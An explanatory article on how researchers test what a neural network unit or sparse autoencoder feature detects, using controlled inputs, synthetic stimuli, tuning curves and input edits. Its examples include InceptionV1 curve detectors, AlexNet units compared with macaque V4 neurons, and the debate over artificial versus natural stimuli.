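# Testing what a neural network unit responds to with synthetic stimuli and targeted input edits

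## From top-activating examples to a testable hypothesis

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can follow. Much of it studies one internal quantity at a time. A researcher collects the inputs that drive the quantity highest, looks for a property they share, and guesses that the quantity tracks that property. In a controlled input test, the researcher checks this guess by making inputs that differ in the property but are otherwise as similar as possible, and measuring whether the quantity varies too. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces this method to the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel, who showed images to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations.

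### Units, activations and top examples

A neuron in an artificial network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. In many networks it then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces any negative result with zero. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) writes this computation as u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where x holds the previous layer's outputs, W the weights and b the constant. The value is called the pre-activation before the ReLU and the activation after it.

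Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same weights at every position, so each channel, which has one set of weights, produces a grid of activations. Each activation depends only on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. For two layers with filters k1 and k2 pixels wide, where the first filter moves s1 pixels at a time, the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a receptive field 1 + (k1 − 1) + (k2 − 1)·s1 pixels wide. With filter widths of 3 and 2 and a step of 3, that is 6 pixels. An edit outside the receptive field cannot change the activation, and if an object is larger than the receptive field, only part of it reaches the unit.

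Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Partly for this reason, much recent work on language models studies sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the first one's activations. Its encoder turns a vector of activations h into a list of coefficients z, and its decoder reconstructs h as b + Dz, where D holds a set of learned directions (notation from Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active entries in z. Each entry of z is one SAE feature. Below, "unit" means a neuron, channel or SAE feature, since the same tests apply to each.

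The usual way to guess what a unit detects is to run a large dataset through the network and sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit. The highest-ranked inputs are called its top-activating examples. They are easy to collect and often look very similar, but they don't isolate a cause. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the picture alone doesn't show which one the unit responded to. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to planes or only to planes in the sky. A larger sample from the same dataset may not help, since most photographs of planes include sky.

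Top-activating examples can be even more misleading in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that activated it most had a different pattern in each dataset. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit encodes that pattern.

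In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) attribute many of these problems to the fact that top examples explain activations correlationally, not causally. They also criticize the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. Asking people whether a description fits the top examples doesn't solve this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that such ratings don't show whether the description fits inputs that activate the unit less strongly, or whether every input that matches the description activates the unit.

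### Clock or curve

Many of the images that most strongly activate one channel in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, are clocks. Most clocks are round, so these images also contain a curved edge. The images therefore fit both the hypothesis that the channel detects clocks and the hypothesis that it detects curves.

Distinguishing between the two hypotheses requires images that have one property without the other. Each property can be present or absent, which gives four kinds of image, and the hypotheses lead to different predictions for the two kinds that have exactly one property. The activations in this table are illustrative, not measured.

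| What drives the unit | Round clock (both) | Square clock (clock only) | Rim of a plate (curve only) | Brick wall (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Clocks | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Either one | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The top of the sorted list contains round clocks, and every row has 100 in the round clock column, so those examples can't distinguish the rows, which differ in the two middle columns.

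Subtracting the unit's response to the square clock from its response to the round clock gives the effect of a curve when a clock is present, and subtracting wall from plate gives the effect without a clock. If only curves drive the unit, both differences are 95. If only clocks do, both are 5. If either is enough, the curve adds 10 with a clock present and 90 without one. If the unit responds strongly only to both together, the curve adds 95 with a clock and 5 without one. Statisticians call a gap between the two differences an interaction, and a large one means that neither "clock" nor "curve" is an adequate description.

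A ReLU can make two additive contributions look like an interaction. Suppose the pre-activation is −100 for the wall, and a clock and a curve each add 60. The square clock and the plate both reach −40, which the ReLU turns into 0, while the round clock reaches 20. Judging by the activations alone, the unit seems to need clock and curve together. Pre-activations are worth recording because they show that the two contributions add.

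A square clock with printed numerals still has curves in its 3, 6, 8 and 9. These are probably too small to matter, since *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the curve units in this layer respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but replacing the numerals with straight hour marks removes the doubt. *Zoom In* also reports that short lines perpendicular to the curve raise the activation slightly. Many clock faces have such lines around the rim, so a curve unit might respond somewhat more to a round clock than to a bare plate. From that difference alone, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the unit responds to clocks as well as curves. Drawing minute marks on the plate would show whether the lines explain the difference. Each cell also needs many images, because any single plate and any single wall differ in many ways besides the curve.

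### What a hypothesis has to predict

A one-word label like "curve" is too vague for a test to refute. A hypothesis about a unit becomes testable once it states which inputs should activate the unit, which should not, and which changes to an input should make no difference. People tend to leave out the last part. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, includes it by pairing the content that should excite a neuron with the dimensions along which that content may vary. A language model then writes 15 image prompts that keep the content and vary it along those dimensions.

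For the InceptionV1 unit, a usable hypothesis might be that it activates for a curved line or boundary of roughly the right radius at one orientation, but not strongly for straight lines, sharp corners or the same curve turned well away from that orientation. Texture and brightness would make no difference, and neither would the particular colours, as long as they contrast. The condition about contrast is needed because Olah and colleagues report somewhat higher activations when the two sides of the curve have different colours.

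The hypothesis determines which edits should leave the activation unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast a grammatical feature with a lexical one. A feature that tracks the past tense should stay active when the experimenter swaps the verbs. If the feature tracks a particular word, replacing that word should turn it off, which would support the hypothesis.

The hypothesis must also include where to measure activation, since a unit has a separate value at every image position, or at every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum over all tokens in an example because a feature may activate on only one of them. Averaging over the same tokens could make a working feature appear inactive.

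### What each kind of test licenses

An insertion test adds the supposed concept to an input that lacks it. If the activation rises, either the concept or something added with it can raise the activation in that context. For example, pasting a round clock into a photograph of a wall also adds a curve, so the unit could be responding to either. If the activation doesn't change, that is some evidence against the hypothesis, but the surroundings may be suppressing the unit, or the insertion may be too small or too crude.

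A removal test takes the concept out of an input that activates the unit. If activation drops, the removed material was necessary for the unit's original level of activation in that input, but it may not be necessary in others. For example, a unit that activates for either clocks or curves will stop activating when an editor deletes the only clock, along with its curved rim, from a picture. If activation doesn't drop, the hypothesis may still be correct, because the picture may contain a second curve in the unit's receptive field. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that necessity and sufficiency in interventions inside a model hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested, and the same applies to edits to the input.

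Hard negatives share surface cues with the concept but lack the concept itself. A dinner plate, which is round and rimmed, can test the clock hypothesis, and a sharp corner at the right orientation can test the curve hypothesis. A low activation shows that the shared cues alone are not enough to activate the unit strongly, while a high one suggests that the unit responds to those cues rather than to the concept. A dataset sometimes contains a hard negative by chance. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an image optimised to activate one unit suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images pointed to fur texture, and the dataset contained a spoon similar to dog fur in texture and colour, which also activated the unit.

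To test invariance, the experimenter changes something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as the curve's colour or background, or swaps a word for a synonym. If the hypothesis is right, the activation should stay roughly the same. This test helps catch descriptions that are too broad, such as "curves" for a unit that responds only to red curves.

Some evidence on how often strong activation misleads comes from research on the human brain. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of generated images for each of 260 visual concepts: images of the concept, images of related things without it (for a person surfing, a man fishing, a beach or a wave), and copies of the concept images edited to remove or replace the concept. Over 70% of the representations that activation-based methods had picked out failed to respond specifically to the concept.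 The test was strict because it scored each location against the related and edited images that activated it most. The responses to the generated images also came from a model rather than a brain scanner. The figure doesn't transfer to network units, but it suggests that the clock problem isn't limited to one channel.

### Four claims inside "this unit detects curves"

Two people can disagree about whether a unit detects curves because they have different claims in mind. "Curve Detectors", a detailed study of the curve units in InceptionV1, distinguishes four such claims.

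Causality is the claim that the unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to appear with them. The two-by-two design, insertion and removal all test this claim directly. The curve researchers based it on attribution, which traces an activation back to the earlier units that produced it, and on feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts an image step by step to raise the activation. Olah and colleagues argue that visualization establishes a causal link because the procedure added everything in the final image to make the neuron fire more.

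Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to explore, not to confirm. They built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a donut. They also found that, through the first two thirds of the layers in an ordinary InceptionV1, a class's visualization produced activations about as different from those for photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes did. They tested visualizations of final-layer units, so this result isn't direct evidence against the visualization of an early curve unit. Still, an optimised image full of curves shows only that curves can activate the unit in that image. Editing a photograph of a clock tests more directly what activates the unit in that photograph.

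Generality is the claim that the unit responds to curves with a wide variety of radii, colours, brightness levels and textures. Invariance tests help assess this claim, and synthetic stimuli suit them well because the experimenter can draw every combination of these properties.

Purity, the claim that the unit has no meaningful second function, is the hardest to support because the unit might respond to something the experimenter did not think to try. Insertion tests do not help. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it would easily pass an insertion test for cat faces. Hard negatives and broad sampling provide better evidence, and the sampling should cover weak activations as well as strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues note that standard labelling methods use only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. For the curve units, Olah and colleagues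 claim only that any other stimulus that activates them must be rare or have a weaker effect.

Calling a set of units a family means claiming that each detects the same shape at a different orientation and that together they cover the full circle. Testing a single unit can't show this, so the experimenter has to rotate one curve through all orientations and record every unit in the set.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

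All of these tests examine what activates a unit, which can differ a good deal from what the unit contributes to the network's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a language-model feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. The two themes make sense together (as in "trade war" or "bidding war"), but neither could be predicted from the other. Across several models, descriptions drawn from top-activating examples were usually better than output-based ones at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and generally worse at predicting its effect on the generated text.

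Testing the effect means intervening on the unit instead of the input. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, give the example of a neuron that detects dogs. If the classifier relies on it, switching it off should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. But an engineer can delete some neurons, which they call frivolous, without harming the network's performance, and such a neuron could still pass every input test for "dog".

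## Designing artificial stimuli and reading tuning curves

A drawing can show a curve of known radius and angle without the clock, branch or sky that might appear with it in a photograph. An experimenter can vary one property of the curve, such as its angle, and record the unit's activation for each drawing. Plotting the activation against that property gives a tuning curve.

### Building the stimulus set

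The hypothesis determines which parameters to vary, which for the InceptionV1 unit are the curve's orientation and radius. The experimenter picks a range for each that extends well past the values expected to activate the unit, and a program draws one image for every combination. Twenty-four orientations and ten radii make 240 images. Adding five line widths and four colour pairs makes 4,800, which still takes little compute to run through the network.

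Everything in the image except the parameters being varied has to be either fixed or random. With a single fixed background, any change in activation must come from the parameters, but the result may hold only for that background. Random backgrounds and colours give a more general result but require many images per grid point. Varying one property sometimes forces another to change. An arc's length equals its radius times the angle it spans (in radians), so if every arc spans a quarter circle, arcs with larger radii are also longer and have more bright pixels. A unit that responds to total brightness would then seem to prefer large radii. Keeping the length constant makes the angle vary instead. The experimenter can draw both versions and check whether the preferred radius stays the same.

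The stimulus also has to fit inside the unit's receptive field. A blank image gives the baseline. Pre-activations are again worth recording alongside activations.

An activation of 40 means little without a scale for comparison. The experimenter can run the same unit on a large set of photographs and report each response to a synthetic stimulus as a percentile of those activations or as a fraction of the highest one. If a smooth tuning curve peaks below the activation for a typical photograph, it is poor evidence that the unit detects the property varied in the stimuli.

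### Reading the plot

Suppose a unit gives these activations for a curve at seven orientations. The numbers are illustrative.

| Orientation | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2.5 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 |

The preferred value is 90°, where the activation peaks. Activation falls to half the peak at 60° and 120°, so the width at half height is 60°. Researchers often fit a bell-shaped Gaussian, A·exp(−(θ − μ)²/2σ²), in which μ is the preferred value and σ sets the width. Here σ is about 25°, which is the width at half height divided by about 2.35. Because the steps are 30°, the real peak could lie a few degrees to either side of 90°.

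Suppose 99% of photographs produce an activation below 30, and the best one reaches 80. The drawn curve activates the unit more than nearly every photograph does, but only half as much as the best one. Something in the best photographs, perhaps texture or a second curve, adds to the response, so it's a candidate for the next parameter.

To test invariance, the experimenter measures the tuning curve again with the stimuli in another colour or position. If the peak drops from 40 to 20 but stays at 90° with the same width, the unit's preference is invariant to the change, but the strength of its response is not. A flat curve at 40 suggests that the property doesn't affect the unit's response, but a flat curve at 0 may just mean that the stimuli never activated the unit.

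Tuning curves for single parameters can also hide interactions. Here is another made-up unit:

| | Curve opens upwards | Curve opens downwards |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 30 pixels | 40 | 0 |
| Radius 60 pixels | 0 | 40 |

The activation is 20 for both directions when averaged over radius, and 20 for both radii when averaged over direction. Both tuning curves are therefore flat, although the unit is highly selective. An experimenter who tested only the smaller radius would conclude that the unit prefers curves that open upwards, which is wrong for the larger radius. A heatmap with direction and radius on its axes and colour for activation would show both peaks. Heatmaps become hard to read beyond two or three parameters, so researchers usually fit a formula instead.

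### Shapes for area V4

Neuroscientists developed this method on animals. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, recorded from 109 neurons in two macaques in V4, an area midway along the part of the primate visual system that handles shape. They built closed shapes out of five kinds of boundary segment: sharp convex points, medium and broad convex curves, and medium and broad concave curves. The 366 stimuli consisted of two plain discs and shapes with two, three or four projections, each shown at up to eight rotations. Because the shapes shared segments but differed in overall form, a neuron's responses could show whether it tracked a whole shape or one part of the outline.

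Experiments on animals have limits that experiments on networks don't. Showing the full set five times takes about 23 minutes of steady fixation by the animal. Pasupathy and Connor left out sharp concave angles partly to limit the size of the set. They also often skipped neurons that seemed to respond only to the orientation of a bar, so their sample doesn't show how common curvature tuning is in V4.

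They described each segment by its curvature c, from −1 (sharply concave) to 1 (sharply convex), and by its angular position a around the shape's centre. The predicted response to a shape is

r = k · max over segments of [exp(−(c − μc)²/2σc²) · exp(−(a − μa)²/2σa²)]

where k sets the scale. The maximum means that only the best-matching segment counts. One neuron had its peak at a curvature of 1.0 and a position of 229.6°, the bottom left, with widths of 0.42 and 26.7°. For a shape whose only sharp point is at 225°, the formula gives 98% of the maximum. Moving the point to 180° reduces its contribution to 18%, and a concavity of −0.3 at 225° contributes less than 1%.

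This neuron also responded much more weakly if the next segment counterclockwise from the point was convex instead of concave. When Pasupathy and Connor added the curvature of both neighbouring segments to the formula, the correlation between its predicted and measured responses rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The addition significantly improved the fit for 94 of the 109 neurons, though the median correlation was still only 0.57.

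Moving the point of a teardrop relative to its body revealed another interaction. The best sideways offset depended significantly on which way the point faced in 26 of 29 neurons. In most of these, the best offset shifted in the direction that kept the tip at a similar place relative to the centre. A tuning curve for offset measured at one orientation would therefore have given a preferred value that did not hold at another. The test also addressed a flaw in the main stimulus set, where most segments pointed outwards, so a segment's direction and position nearly always changed together.

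In *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014) used the same recordings to test a rival explanation. It holds that V4 neurons respond only to how much contrast an image has at each orientation and level of detail, regardless of where in the image it is. Rotating a shape by 180° leaves those amounts unchanged, so such a neuron should respond equally to both versions. For 68 of the 109 neurons, the two responses were about as similar as responses to other rotations of the same shape. Simulated neurons that followed the rival explanation gave much more similar responses than the real ones did, although a few real neurons did fit it.

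### The same shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, ran this experiment on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The last layer has one unit for each of 1,000 object categories. The researchers analysed 22,096 units, using only the central copy of each convolutional channel.

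The researchers used 362 shapes by their count, white on black, the largest 32 pixels wide in a 227-pixel-wide image. At that size, the shapes fit inside the receptive fields from Conv2 onwards, with room to shift position. In the convolutional layers, the shapes produced at least as wide a range of responses as photographs did. From FC6 on, the range was only a third to a half as wide as for photographs. Thirteen percent of units output zero for every shape and 7% responded to only one, and the researchers excluded units whose responses were sparser than those of any V4 neuron.

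For each remaining unit, they tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one for which the curvature formula's predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. Before any correction for noise, the median correlation was 0.48 for the V4 neurons and somewhat higher in every layer from Conv2 to FC8. After a correction for noise, which affects the neurons' responses but not AlexNet's, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer.

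Two controls make these correlations more convincing. With 65,536 combinations to choose from, some good fits might arise by chance, so Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the formula again. Before shuffling, 99% of units had correlations above 0.07, and afterward 99% were below it. They also tested an AlexNet with random weights. About 14% of its units had correlations above 0.5, though none reached the top of the trained network's range. An untrained network can therefore produce moderately good fits to a tuning formula.

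The V4 neurons keep their shape preferences when the shape moves, so a good fit at one position isn't enough. Pospisil and colleagues moved the whole set of shapes across each unit's receptive field in steps of two pixels. They then summed the covariances between the responses at every pair of positions and divided by the sum of the products of their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the pattern of preferences is the same at every position and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

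Conv2 unit 113 shows why the invariance measure uses the pattern of responses across shapes, not their overall strength. The formula fit its responses well (a correlation of 0.78), with a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the correlation with its responses at the centre was near zero, so the unit preferred different shapes there. Only Conv5 and the three fully connected layers had median invariance close to or above that of the V4 neurons. The best unit on both measures, in FC7, had an invariance of 0.91 and a correlation with the formula of 0.77. The highest values in V4, from two different neurons, were 0.97 and 0.80.

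In the last check, Pospisil and colleagues used 50,000 photographs to examine the ten units in each layer that best matched V4 on both measures. They looked at which photographs activated each unit most and which parts of them were responsible. Unit 113 responded to lines at one orientation, including those in textures. Shapes with a point at the upper left had activated it because they have long edges running towards that point, so the description based on the fit was wrong even though the fit was good. Units in Conv3 to Conv5 more often responded to the boundaries of objects, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw or the pointed tops of wolf ears and steeples.

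Shape accounted for only part of the response in the fully connected layers. The unit for the category "red wolf" preferred shapes with upward points, but for the ten selected units in FC8, the best photograph produced on average more than eight times the response of the best shape. In Conv2 to Conv4, the ratio was about two.

### What the reviewers objected to

eLife published the reviewers' objections with the paper. The reviewers considered the analysis solid but doubted that the findings were new. They expected similar tuning because evolution and training had both adapted a visual system to natural images, and they noted that convolutional networks are position-invariant by design. They also said the study offered no new principle that would help anyone build a better model or experiment.

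Fully connected units in the untrained network, which has the same architecture as the trained one, very rarely reached the median position invariance of their trained counterparts. Convolution puts a copy of the same unit at every position, but that doesn't make any single copy invariant to position.

Pospisil and colleagues answered the charge that their result was predictable more with argument than with results. They pointed out that AlexNet has no feedback connections, that the monkeys grew up in a colony and had never seen most of AlexNet's categories, and that neuroscientists don't agree on what V4 neurons encode. They added that critics could also have called a difference between the two systems unsurprising. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the result was unlikely beforehand. As for usefulness, they had identified specific units that others can now study. They also conceded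 that only a minority of units match V4 when the comparison includes position invariance, responses to photographs and response strength.

### Artificial or natural stimuli

Unit 113 illustrates an old dispute in neuroscience on a small scale. Two essays in the December 2005 issue of Nature Neuroscience set out the opposing positions.

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued that researchers should build models from artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones. Their main reason was that the properties of natural images are correlated, as clocks and curves are, which makes it hard to tell which property a neuron responds to. Statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. They also said that researchers had discovered every major refinement to the standard model of the primary visual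 cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) with stimuli such as bars and gratings rather than natural images. If a model fails on natural scenes, the failure doesn't show which part is missing, so researchers need artificial stimuli to find out. They made an exception for exploring poorly understood areas, where natural images may be the only way to begin.

Felsen and Dan (2005) argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital, because the goal is to understand how neurons process what an animal encounters, and most existing ideas came from simple parametric stimuli. A neuron's tuning may also change with the kind of image. Felsen et al. (2005) compared what cortical neurons were sensitive to in natural, random and synthetic images, and their results suggested that context influences the responses. At the 2016 Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice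 versus realism as an experimental methodology*, Johannes Burge made the related complaint that many models in the field account very well for artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. One likely reason is that a grid of artificial stimuli leaves out so much variation. According to *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response*, natural stimuli with the same speed or depth differ from one another far more than the usual laboratory stimuli do.

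Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks that proponents of simple stimuli and proponents of natural ones both want to characterise a system over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that drive it. Simple stimuli do this well near the eye, where responses are roughly additive. Deeper in the visual system, neurons respond to so few of the possible images that a grid or random noise may miss all of them, and natural images are a quicker way to find them. He places computer-generated images between simple stimuli and natural images.

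Much of the practical conflict disappears for network units because their responses are free of noise and trials take little compute, so an experimenter can run both kinds of stimulus on the same unit. The problem of correlated properties remains, and Rust and Movshon's order of work seems right for it. Photographs showed that the description of unit 113 was wrong. The next step in confirming that it responds to lines is to draw straight lines with no corner, and corners with only short sides.

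### Anti-preferred stimuli

Top-activating examples cover one end of a unit's range, but the other end can matter too. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the responses of individual V4 neurons, and used each network to search 500,000 natural images for the ten with the highest predicted response and the ten with the lowest. They then showed these images to the monkey. The typical low image gave a response at about the 6th percentile of responses to random images, and the typical high image at about the 98th. The low images, which the researchers call anti-preferred, pushed neurons below their rate for a blank grey screen and had features as varied and specific as those of the high images.

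In a network, the ReLU hides any such suppression. Gondur and colleagues measured skewness, which is near 0 for a distribution with two similar tails and higher for one with a single long tail. Median skewness was 0.87 for their V4 neurons and 2.06 for post-ReLU units in a middle layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. Suppression is visible in the pre-activations. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the photographs that drove AlexNet units most negative and found that a Conv5 unit activated by the rounded tops of white dogs' heads was suppressed most by human faces below the eyebrows. On a tuning curve, suppression appears as a dip below the blank-image baseline if the plot uses pre-activations.

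Gondur and colleagues also tested how much images from the low end help predict a unit's other responses. They trained small networks to imitate the V4 models, using different selections of images. With fewer than about 5,000 images, a mix of preferred and anti-preferred ones worked better than a random selection, while preferred images alone worked worse. For ResNet50 units after the ReLU, preferred images alone beat random ones, but adding images from the low end still improved the predictions substantially. They explain that if a unit detects dogs, a predictor trained only on images of dogs may learn small differences between breeds and sizes but never learn that the unit ignores cats, airplanes and fruit.

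## Curve detectors in a vision model

Curve detectors are probably the best-characterised neurons in InceptionV1. The main study, published by Nick Cammarata and colleagues in 2020, covers ten units in an early layer, 3b. One of them is 3b:379 (channel 379), whose top-activating examples contain many clocks. The researchers chose curve detectors partly because curves are easy to draw, and partly because these units are close enough to the image that a person can trace their connections back to the pixels. They also hoped to persuade researchers who doubt that neurons often track properties people can name, and who suspect that an apparent dog detector really tracks texture or something else that accompanies dogs. Curves suited this purpose because they are only slightly more complex than edges, and nearly everyone accepts that edge detectors exist.

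### Unit 3b:379 on photographs

InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. On crops of these photographs, each the size of the unit's receptive field, 3b:379 has an average pre-activation of about −200 and activates 11% of the time. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so they become rarer by a constant factor with each equal increase in activation.

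Cammarata and colleagues randomly sampled images from every part of this range. The strongest activations came from curves similar to the one in the unit's feature visualization. Weakly positive activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Most images with activations near zero had straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative pre-activations came from curves turned more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. This is hard to reconcile with the clock hypothesis, because there is no obvious reason why a clock detector's lowest values would come from curves in the wrong orientation.

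Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The set contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit range of activation. He labelled an image "curve" if an arc near the preferred orientation crossed most of the image's width, and "imperfect curve" if the arc had a significant defect. Images with a curve more than 45° from the preferred orientation were "opposing", and images without a curve were "unrelated". The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the images labelled "curve" had the highest activations.

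A set with equal numbers of images from each activation band shows how reliably a strong activation indicates a curve, but not how rare strong activations are. Most images that activate the unit do so weakly. Once the researchers weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs, most of the images labelled "curve" seemed to activate the unit weakly or not at all. They attribute this at least partly to labelling errors. In an illustrative set of 100,000 crops, 89,000 leave the unit at zero, 10,000 activate it at 50 and 1,000 activate it at 400. If the labeller mistakes 1% of the inactive crops for curves, that makes 890 false curves, almost as many as there are strong activations.

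They therefore measured how much each activation value a contributes to the expected activation, E[a] = Σ a·p(a), where p(a) is the share of crops with activation a. Each value contributes a·p(a). In the example, the weak crops add 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 to the total activation and the strong ones add 1,000 × 400 = 400,000. The strong crops are one percent of all crops but supply 44% of the expected activation. Inactive crops contribute nothing, so errors among them no longer count.

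By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. The other 45% comes from images in which Cammarata saw no curve, or a curve at the wrong orientation. The researchers suspect labelling errors and noisy images here too. After hundreds of images, Cammarata began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. When the researchers traced the activations back through the network, they found subtle curves in many of the "unrelated" images, and they describe the unit as a superhuman curve detector in those cases.

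That may be right, but the second look wasn't blind. The researchers knew the images had activated the unit when they searched them for curves. An equally careful search of crops that didn't activate the unit would show how often it misses a faint curve. Until someone relabels the 45% blind, some of it could also reflect a minor second function.

### Tracing an activation back one layer

Cammarata and colleagues used attribution to find out which part of a clock activates the unit. A 3b unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so it splits into a constant plus one contribution for each channel and position that feeds it from the previous layer, 3a. Each contribution is the earlier unit's activation times its weight. For example, a clock's pre-activation of 300 might consist of 380 from early curve units along the rim, 40 from line units at the minute marks, −60 from curve units facing the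 opposite way, and a constant of −60 (again, illustrative numbers). The rim then accounts for most of the activation. If the unit were a clock detector, the hands and numerals should also make large contributions.

A list of thousands of contributions is hard to read, so the researchers optimised an image to activate the 3a units in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The image shows both what excited the unit and what inhibited it. For the clock photographs, it showed the curved edge.

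The weights fit this account. Olah and colleagues report that positive weights, arranged along a curve, connect an early curve unit in 3a to a 3b curve unit of the same orientation. At each point on its preferred curve, the 3b unit in effect responds to a smaller curve along the tangent. Early curve units of the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause of activation in the weights, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

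Attribution has two weaknesses as evidence that curves excite the unit. InceptionV1 computes these units in two steps with a ReLU in between, and the researchers often multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU and makes the contributions approximate. The larger problem is that attribution stops at 3a, so the claim that the rim excited the unit assumes that the 3a units respond to curves. That assumption also needs testing. Tracing those units back eventually reaches the pixels, but editing the image tests the whole chain at once.

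### Rotating photographs

The researchers first took photographs that activated one curve unit, rotated them step by step, and recorded the activation of every curve unit in the family. They call the resulting plot a joint tuning curve. Each unit's activation forms a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation falls, the next unit's rises. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about their lack of tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons.

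Rotating a photograph leaves the object, its colours and its texture almost unchanged. If a unit responds to a crop of a clock but stops responding after a quarter turn, it can't be responding to clocks as such. The crop must contain only part of the rim, because turning a whole clock face about its centre leaves the rim unchanged. Rotated photographs also can't show whether the unit needs a smooth arc or just something at the right angle.

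Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, extended the idea to all of layer 3b. She made 32 versions of each photograph, from 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict the layer's activations on all 32 from its activations on the original. Each learned feature therefore has a set of predicted activations for every rotation. These predictions repeat after 180° for line features, because a line turned halfway round is the same line, but only after 360° for curve features. The method can therefore separate line features from curve features using only photographs.

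### Drawn curves

ImageNet contains almost every kind of curve, but the curves aren't labeled by radius and orientation. The researchers therefore wrote a program to draw curves, varying the two properties together and plotting activation as a heatmap. The best drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Even in an exponential distribution, where extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, a value that high occurs about once in 70 billion samples. The drawings clearly activate the unit strongly enough to test it, but these activations are far outside its usual range, so the peak of the heatmap is a poor guide to how strongly ordinary curves activate it.

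Cammarata and colleagues cite the drawings mainly as evidence for generality, and rely on feature visualization and attribution to show causality. The drawings seem to be better evidence for causality than either. A drawn arc contains no clock, so if it activates the unit this strongly, a curve alone is enough. The study did not test a clock without curves, such as a square one, so clocks could still have a small extra effect.

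Feature visualization is weaker evidence of what a unit responds to, because the optimiser can add anything that raises the activation and a person must then decide which parts of the image matter. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can do this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, also using InceptionV1. They made two versions of photographs that strongly activated a unit, covering a 90-pixel square where it reduced the activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants had to pick the version that activated the unit more. With visualizations of the unit as a guide, they were right 68% of the time, against 60% with no guide and 50% by chance. Ordinary top-activating photographs helped about as much (66–67%), although they supposedly can't separate cause from correlation.

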